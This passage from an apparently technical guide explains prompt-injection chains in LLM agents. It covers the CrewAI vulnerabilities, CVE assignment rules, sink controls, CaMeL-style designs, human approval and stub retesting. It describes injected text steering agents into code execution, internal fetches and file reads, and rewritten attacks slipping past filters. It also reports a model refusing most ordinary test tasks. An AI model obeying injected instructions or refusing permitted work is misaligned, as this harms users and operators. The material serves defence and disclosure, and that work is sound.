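Some labels are wrong. One Mattermost record under CWE-1426 describes a missing permission check that let users see when others had read a channel. vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* includes a flaw in building-control software that loads files from the wrong folder. That flaw probably belongs under CWE-427 and was mislabeled because of a typing error. With so few records, mistakes like these can noticeably distort a count of AI vulnerabilities.

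### Several owners, and the CrewAI disclosure

In the invoice case, one company owns every component except the model. In other cases, the application, the framework and the model may have three different owners, and each owner needs a different part of the report.

| Recipient | What to send | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Application owner | The whole chain, with evidence from their system | Stop the harm, search the logs, warn users |
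| Framework or tool author | The smallest program that reproduces the unsafe step, without the customer's name or data | Repair it for every application |
| Model provider | The injection technique, its success rate and the kind of output it produced | Train or filter against it |
| Coordinator | The full report and a list of everyone contacted so far | Reach silent vendors and agree on a date |

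The finder usually reports to the application owner first, because the owner can switch off a tool the same day. A tester under contract also needs the client's agreement before telling anyone else. The 2024 CVE rules require a supplier that assigns its own CVE IDs to notify the maker of a faulty component, if that maker also assigns them. Many open-source maintainers don't assign CVE IDs, so the finder shouldn't assume the supplier will tell them.

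CrewAI, an open-source framework for systems in which several agents work together, went through this process in 2026. Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata found four flaws. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which coordinates disclosures with sponsorship from CISA, notified CrewAI on January 5 and published its note, VU#221883, on March 30. The version cited here, *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026), is the May 20 revision.

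| CVE | Flaw | What the attacker gets | CrewAI's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-2275 | A tool that should run code inside Docker, which isolates it, falls back to a weaker Python sandbox when it can't reach Docker | Code execution | Removed the tool |
| CVE-2026-2287 | The framework doesn't properly check that Docker is still running | Code execution | Removed the tool |
| CVE-2026-2286 | Search tools don't check the addresses they fetch | Content from internal and cloud services | Added an address check |
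| CVE-2026-2285 | A tool that loads JSON data files doesn't check their paths | Files on the server | Added a path check |

CERT/CC says that an attacker could chain the four flaws through prompt injection, and that exploiting CVE-2026-2275 may enable the others. It doesn't say what each flaw supplies to the next, which an ordered list of links would have shown. Judging by the descriptions, an injected prompt could probably reach the search tools and the JSON loader directly, without running any code. If so, CrewAI had several sinks behind one entry link, and an operator who disabled only the code tool would have remained exposed to the address and file flaws. Three of the note's four workarounds concern that tool or Docker. Only the fourth, limiting or sanitising untrusted input, would have helped with those two flaws.

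Before publication, CrewAI responded only on the two code-execution flaws. It accepted that its sandbox had failed to block a dangerous module, but pointed out that its documentation described the fallback and said that users who needed strict isolation should keep Docker available. That defence is weak for an agent that reads strangers' text, because the switch happened silently and an operator could lose the isolation without changing anything. CrewAI seems to have come to agree, since by May 20 it had removed the tool and added address and path checks to more than 20 others. Operators can still turn on a setting that allows unsafe paths.

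The note lists CrewAI as the only vendor. Leaving out the model providers makes sense, since every repair was in the framework. People running CrewAI applications had to rely on the public note because nobody has a list of everyone who builds on an open-source framework. The note is now confusing because its main text still says that no complete patch exists, while CrewAI's statement further down says that current releases fix everything. SecurityWeek's *CrewAI Vulnerabilities Expose Devices to Hacking* reports the older position. After a fix, finders should ask for corrections and correct their own articles.

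### Which links get a CVE ID

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) are organisations that the CVE Program authorises to assign IDs, and many are suppliers that cover their own products. Under the 2024 rules, a CNA must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, such as artificial intelligence, so an AI product has to pass the same tests as any other. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, sets out several tests that matter for chains.

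- The flaw should have a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access. A chatbot that writes something rude doesn't qualify.
- Getting past a detection method that everyone knows to be imperfect should not count by itself. Evading an injection classifier, as EchoLeak did, would rarely earn an ID without the rest of the chain.
- An insecure default setting should count, especially if it is surprising or poorly documented. A CNA may decide otherwise if the setting is well documented and widely known, which is close to what CrewAI argued.
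- Conditions that produce a vulnerability only in combination should count as one vulnerability. CNAs should also consider whether developers can fix two flaws independently.

The 2024 edition adds that a CNA unsure whether vulnerabilities are independent should assign a single ID. CVE-2026-2275 and CVE-2026-2287 are a borderline case because both describe the fallback from Docker. But blocking the missing module and refusing to run without Docker would be separate changes, so two IDs are defensible.

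The 2024 edition also advises against IDs for products that were never publicly available, so the invoice assistant would get none if the company built it for itself, however serious the loss. When products are vulnerable because of how they use another product, the number of IDs depends on whether that other product can be used securely. If it can, each vulnerable product gets its own ID, and if not, they all share one. This favours separate IDs for applications built on language models, because a developer can use a model securely for many purposes by checking its output.

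NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* reaches the same conclusion by comparing a model with a database. When an attacker extracts data through SQL injection, the database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application that exposed it. NVIDIA argues that a CVE ID helps only when it identifies a specific weakness that somebody can fix, whereas all models are susceptible to hostile prompts. Its one possible exception is a model whose training data an attacker deliberately poisoned, because the ID would then identify a particular set of bad weights. According to CVE Board minutes, the program's AI working group holds a similar view, that most issues arise in applications of models.

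The practical part of this argument is sound, because people use an ID to find out what to update, and an operator can install a repaired framework. The claim that the model is "behaving as expected" is weaker support. A model, unlike a database, can't reliably keep commands and data apart. Models also differ greatly in how often they comply, as the TicketOracle trials showed, so a provider could in principle publish an ID for a version with an unusual weakness and name the version that fixes it. For now, a finder should expect IDs for the application, framework or tool, and describe the model's part in the text.

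It is harder to predict whether a flaw in a hosted product will get a CVE ID. The CVE format has a tag for flaws that exist only in hosted services, and Microsoft assigned an ID to EchoLeak. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns IDs for software it distributes but not for problems on its servers, and it excludes jailbreaks from the policy. The lack of an ID is therefore weak evidence of how serious a flaw in a hosted assistant was.

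If the supplier is a CNA, the finder should ask it first for a CVE ID, because the rules give the CNA with the most appropriate scope the first chance to assign one. If a flaw is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the request goes to a higher level of the program. If the flaw isn't public yet, a finder who disagrees with the CNA has to use the dispute process.

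### What to withhold until a fix exists

The people fixing the chain need everything required to reproduce it, sent through a private channel. The public needs much less, mainly the affected product and versions, the possible harm, and what to switch off. Until a fix is available, the finder should withhold from the public the exact wording of the injection, working code, and any other detail that would make the flaws easier for an attacker to find. Public accounts should never include credentials or personal data collected during testing, and a reviewer rarely needs more than a redacted sample of them.

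A chain complicates the timing of disclosure because the owners of its links finish their repairs at different times. Suppose the application owner disables a tool in a day but the framework author needs two months. A public account of the first repair would expose every other application built on the framework. The finder should agree on one disclosure date with everyone involved and say in advance what will happen if somebody misses it. If one owner's repair leaves another link open, the finder can describe the repaired link and leave out the open one.

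CERT/CC's note shows how hard it is to decide which details to publish. The first revision came out 84 days after CrewAI heard of the flaws, when no complete patch was available. It contained no attack code, and operators needed its advice on disabling the tool. But it also named the Python module that the sandbox had failed to block, which pointed attackers to the way out of it. Operators could have followed the workarounds without that detail. The harm was probably small, since anyone could read the blocklist in CrewAI's public code, but the same detail about a closed product would have been worth withholding.

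### Faults that get reports rejected

Others besides Google are struggling with the volume of reports, and Cybersecurity Dive (2026) notes that some are completely inaccurate. At the CVE Program's (2026) July 30 forum on AI-enabled discovery, participants complained of duplicates, false positives, hallucinated findings and reports so long that they hid the genuine flaws. Stig Palmquist, who spoke about the burden on open-source maintainers, asked for only the detail needed to understand and reproduce a problem. Tests and a proposed patch help too, though Ken Williams of Broadcom warned that AI tools can find a real flaw and still recommend a poor fix.

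Reports of chains through a model have some characteristic faults of their own.

- The only evidence is the model's word, with no log entry to back it up.
- There is a gap in the middle. The finder shows that the model will write a command and that a tool can run commands, but never that this output reaches that tool.
- The attack affects only the finder's own session, with no way to bring it to anybody else.
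- The sink is already known. A new prompt that reaches an old flaw is usually a duplicate, so it pays to search existing records by the sink's label as well as by "prompt injection".
- The set-up is one that nobody would run. A finder who had to switch off a product's protections should say so under preconditions, and explain why real users might do the same.
- The report went to a programme whose scope excludes it, or to the owner of a link that works correctly.

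The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets requirements that other finders could adopt. Participating AI companies must provide reproducible evidence, have a human validate each finding, give complete weakness labels and propose a fix where feasible. They must also notify the supplier before going public, and must not assign a CVE ID when the only exposed installations are unsupported or have no real security relevance. Anyone who finds a chain with an AI tool can meet the most important of these requirements by running the attack once themselves, from the first message to the harm, before sending the report.

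## Breaking the chain and checking the repair

A team that receives a good report can usually break the chain in several places, but some repairs fail as soon as an attacker finds better wording.

| Where to intervene | What it stops | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Some simple attacks | Almost nothing | The model may ignore them, and their effect varies between models |
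| Model training | Many known attacks, in every application that uses the model | The provider's time, and some refusals of ordinary work | A new attack works, or the operator switches models |
| Input and output filters | Attacks and secrets with a recognisable form | False alarms and lost text | The attacker rewords the text |
| A check before the sink | Any output that breaks a rule, whatever caused it | A separate rule for each sink | The rule misses a form, or the harmful value looks ordinary |
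| Authority granted | Everything beyond the component's permissions | Features that need those permissions | The harm lies within the permissions |
| Network rules | Connections to forbidden destinations | A list that somebody has to maintain | An approved service relays the data |

Instructions, training and filters make an attack less likely to manipulate the model. If one does, checks, permissions and network rules can still prevent the harm.

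Filters can look much stronger than they are when tested only against fixed attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested ten defences against fixed attacks and against attacks that a second model rewrote over six rounds, using only feedback on whether each version had worked. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a classifier called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let 28% of the rewritten ones succeed. PIGuard and another filter also cut the agents' success on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed.

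A cautious model may also refuse legitimate tasks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 ordinary tasks with no attack present. They suspect that the model associated the test environment with attacks, so it may refuse far less often in real use.

### Why prompt injection has no parameterised query

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that developers should stop expecting a complete cure for prompt injection. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by separating commands from values, but a language model only predicts the next token and has no such separation. Training a model to favour instructions, or marking some text as data, tries to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it.

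David C therefore calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may not suit the application.

The low attack success rates of recent models don't refute this argument, which is about guarantees. A value in a parameterised query can never run as a command, whereas a model that resists 99% of attacks is still vulnerable to the other 1%. The comparison with SQL injection is misleading for a model's input but still useful for its output.

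David C also passes on a design rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have only the powers its owner would give that stranger. If applied strictly, the rule would have stopped EchoLeak by keeping the outsider's email apart from company files.

### Controls for each sink

| Sink | Main control | What it leaves open |
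|---|---|---|
| Browser page | Encode text for the exact place where it will appear | Misleading text and links |
| SQL written by the model | A read-only account limited to the user's own rows, and a check on the parsed query | Slow queries and wrong answers |
| Record identifier | The server checks ownership, taking the user's identity from the login session | Misuse of the user's own records |
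| URL fetch | The application builds the address from a fixed list of destinations | Misuse of a permitted destination |
| Payment | An employee confirms any new account with the payee, using contact details already on file | A wrong amount sent to the right payee |
| Shell or code interpreter | A sandbox with no credentials or outside connections | Damage inside the sandbox |
| Template engine | The application passes the reply to a fixed template as a value | Misleading text |
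| XML parser | The parser refuses external entities and document type definitions | False values in the fields |

OWASP recommends context-aware encoding for browsers because the same characters can be harmless in a paragraph and dangerous inside a script or a web address. If users need formatted replies, the application can allow a short list of elements and load images only from its own storage. It has to apply these rules to each piece of a reply as it arrives, since SearchLeak acted before the application wrapped the finished answer.

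OWASP also recommends parameterised queries for every database operation that involves model output. They work when a developer writes the query and the model supplies only a value, such as a city. But on the job board that Pedro and colleagues built, the model wrote the whole query. A command to delete a table needs no outside value, so a parameterised interface would run it as written.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian make the same point and recommend read-only roles, lists of permitted tables and checks on the parsed query. For these checks, the application breaks the query into its grammatical parts, accepts only a single read statement, and compares each table and function with a list. Searching the raw text for forbidden words is less reliable. A ban on "drop" would block a visitor looking for work as a drop-off driver, while an attacker might find a harmful function that isn't among the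 forbidden words.

A read-only account can still read other people's rows, so the database also has to limit each query to the rows the logged-in user may see. If visitors mostly ask the same few questions, developers can write those queries themselves and let the model choose one and fill in the values, so that parameters work again.

The same approach suits URL fetches. TicketOracle's model could name a concert and leave the application to build the address. If the application must accept whole addresses, it has to check where each one leads, including after redirects, and reject any that reach the server itself or a private network. Network rules can also block those destinations. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian add that an administrative interface should require a login instead of trusting every request from the same machine.

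Confirmation of a payment is independent only if none of the evidence comes from the suspect message. In the invoice case, an employee who called the phone number printed on the invoice might reach the attacker.

### Designs that limit injected text

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns that work toward this goal by restricting what the agent can do.

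| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Choose a different permitted action, if the text is in the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of those calls, such as the body of an email |
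| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Corrupt the values that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and tool-less models | Corrupt the values that the program handles |
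| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as the choice of query |

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is an elaborate form of "code, then execute". *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

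1. A privileged model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program, starting with the tool that fetches the email.
3. The program gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and must return something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. These tags are called capabilities. A value derived from untrusted data inherits its tags, so Bob's address counts as untrusted.
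5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code inspects the arguments and their tags. If the address isn't already known and trusted, the system can refuse to send the message or ask the user.

The first three steps follow the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. On their own, they would stop the email from adding a step to the program, but the email could still replace Bob's address with the attacker's. The tags and policies address that substitution. CaMeL protects an agent roughly as a parameterised query protects a database, because the planner sets the commands before any untrusted value arrives.

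### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

The CaMeL paper says the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks. Later tests by other teams mostly support the security claim but show a large loss of usefulness.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran the banking tasks. A few attacks succeeded with CaMeL's policies off. With the policies on, every attack failed in the runs that finished, but the agent completed only 37.5% of the ordinary tasks, about half as many as with them off. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested, but it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. Peters-Gill and colleagues left the policies out and measured only how planning without seeing tool results affected performance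 on a benchmark of industrial maintenance work. CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that newly written attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% of the time with CaMeL, which completed 27.5% of the tasks. Every percentage in that comparison is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests that it covered only about 40 cases, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

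Some of the loss comes from planning before seeing any data, and the rest from policies that forbid what the user asked for. Suppose the user wants the assistant to pay whatever bill is in a file. The account number comes from an untrusted document, so a strict policy blocks the payment. A looser policy lets an attacker who can replace the file receive the money. Garby and colleagues built an agent that can override its own tracking in such cases. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, and both used this method. Tracking where data came from cannot distinguish an honest bill from a false one, so payments need a separate confirmation.

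Several papers from 2026 repair or extend CaMeL:

- **Leaks in the tracking.** Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL tags a variable when the program changes it, but not when a secret condition causes the program to skip the change. The unchanged value then reveals the secret. Their own interpreter comes with a computer-checked proof that rules out this kind of leak.
- **Whole plans.** CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the entire program before any tool runs, for example to make sure that an approval comes before the step that disconnects a computer. If the plan fails, the planner receives the offending sequence and tries again.
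- **Screens.** An agent that operates a computer through its display normally looks before every click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write every branch in advance, and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers couldn't add steps, but they could steer the agent between existing ones. A fake cookie notice in an advertisement could attract a click that the plan had meant for a real notice.
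- **Several agents.** In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one agent copied text from a database into its request to another, which treated the text as its user's instructions and emailed job applicants' data to an outsider. Each agent was running CaMeL. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent had its own. None succeeded when agents passed untrusted values through a separate channel that the receiving planner couldn't read.

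### Whether strict checks make agents useless

Most of the controls in the sink table barely affect honest users, who have no reason to ask a support chatbot for a stranger's order, and few of whom want a reply to run a script. Designs that stop an agent from acting on what it reads make it much less useful. An agent that completes 37.5% of its tasks is hard to sell, and developers who remember such figures may wrongly decide that security and usefulness are incompatible.

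The tasks that those designs hamper most also tend to be the most dangerous. Ma and colleagues grouped tasks by how much the user left open. Some requests, such as "do everything on my to-do list" at some web address, let outside text decide the action, so whoever can edit the page can in effect act with the user's authority. On an undefended agent running GPT-4o-mini, the fixed attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on these requests and at most 63.9% of the time when the user named the action.

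Some defences sacrifice less usefulness. Progent limits tool calls to what the user's request seems to need, and ROPE requires sensitive values to trace back to the user. In the same tests, both let through at most 11% of attacks in any group of tasks and reduced usefulness by at most seven percentage points. Some of the researchers who ran these tests also developed ROPE, so its result would benefit from an independent test.

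Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept the objection for general-purpose agents. They doubt that such agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so they recommend building narrower ones. That seems right for a shop's chatbot, which needs perhaps a dozen actions, but it is little help to someone who wants an assistant for all their work. The practical compromise there is to let the assistant read and draft freely, with strict checks on the few actions that are hard to undo.

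### Human approval

Developers often plan to settle difficult cases by asking the user, but the evidence that this works as a routine control is poor. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most prompts probably concern safe commands.

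A test of dangerous commands gives stronger evidence. According to Hyrax, human testers in Anthropic's study caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier caught 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these results, because agents that interrupt less get more work done. The classifier also has the weaknesses of any filter, and it missed about one dangerous command in nine.

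Approval also fails when people can't see what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 incident reports partly to failures in user review. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; for example, it showed a command that ran a script but not what the script did. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the action itself may not include the information a person needs. The clerk in the invoice case saw a genuine supplier and a correct amount, but not the account number that the assistant had passed on.

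Approval works better when it is rare and specific. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox reduced its approval prompts by 84%. The remaining prompts should come from the application's own code and state the actual effect, such as the payee, account and amount. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) proposes tying each approval to that exact effect, so that an agent can't describe one action and perform another. The application must also prevent the model from giving the approval itself, which was possible in MoviePilot.

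### Retesting with a stub

Running the original prompt again after a repair can show that the repair failed, but it provides very little evidence that the repair worked. The attack may have failed by chance, or the repair may recognise only that wording. PIGuard would have passed such a test perfectly. In *The Devil is in the Context*, none of the original attacks worked on a recent model even without a defence, but 17.5% of the new attacks did.

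A better test replaces the model with a stub, a short program that returns whatever the tester chooses. David C tells designers to assume that an attacker can cause whatever harm direct access to the application's tools would allow, and a tester can use the stub to apply that assumption.

1. On a test copy with invented data, replace every model that reads text from a possible attacker. Leave the parsers, permissions and network rules as they are on the live system.
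2. For each traced path, have the stub return the worst output that the sink might accept. Vary its form: use both ways of writing a link, send the reply in pieces, and fill in any confirmation field.
3. Look for the effect at the sink, in the database or the server's log.
4. Have the stub return ordinary output too, so that a repair that blocks everything doesn't pass.
5. Add the test to the automated ones that run after every change to the code, permissions or framework.

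| Sink | What the stub returns | Safe result |
|---|---|---|
| Browser page | Markup with a script and an outside image | The page shows text and contacts no outside server |
| SQL database | A deletion, then a read of another user's rows | The database refuses both |
| Record identifier | Another customer's order number | The server returns nothing |
| URL fetch | An internal address, then a permitted one that redirects there | No request reaches the internal service |
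| Payment | A valid account that isn't in the supplier's record | The payment waits for confirmation |

The stub behaves the same way every time, so one run of each case is usually enough, and the tester doesn't need to measure a success rate. The result also still holds if the operator later switches to a cheaper model with the same tools. To test for leaks, the tester gives the stub an invented secret, as if the model had found it in a company file, and has the stub try every route by which data could leave the application.

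In a design like CaMeL, the stub should replace the quarantined model. Replacing the planner too is a fair test only if the user might be the attacker, because the design relies on the planner receiving no hostile input.

A stub tests only the paths and outputs that the tester thought of. The validator in Semantic Kernel would have passed a stub test that used only the names on its list. The test also needs a rule for what counts as harm. That rule is easy to write for a deleted table but hard to write for a refund that looks reasonable.

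### When to repair the model too

Repairing the model is the main remedy when no sink is involved, as with hazardous instructions or memorised private data. It is also worth doing when no check can separate good output from bad, as with false advice planted in a document or a plausible refund. A provider's repair also reaches applications whose developers never fix the sink.

A more resistant model gives the team some protection while it writes a sound check, and reduces the number of attacks that reach the check once it exists. Resistance can also help defenders notice attacks. David C expects attackers will usually have to refine their wording, so failed tool calls in the logs may be the first sign of an attack. A team that installs a more resistant model should therefore keep recording the calls the application refuses and have somebody look at them.
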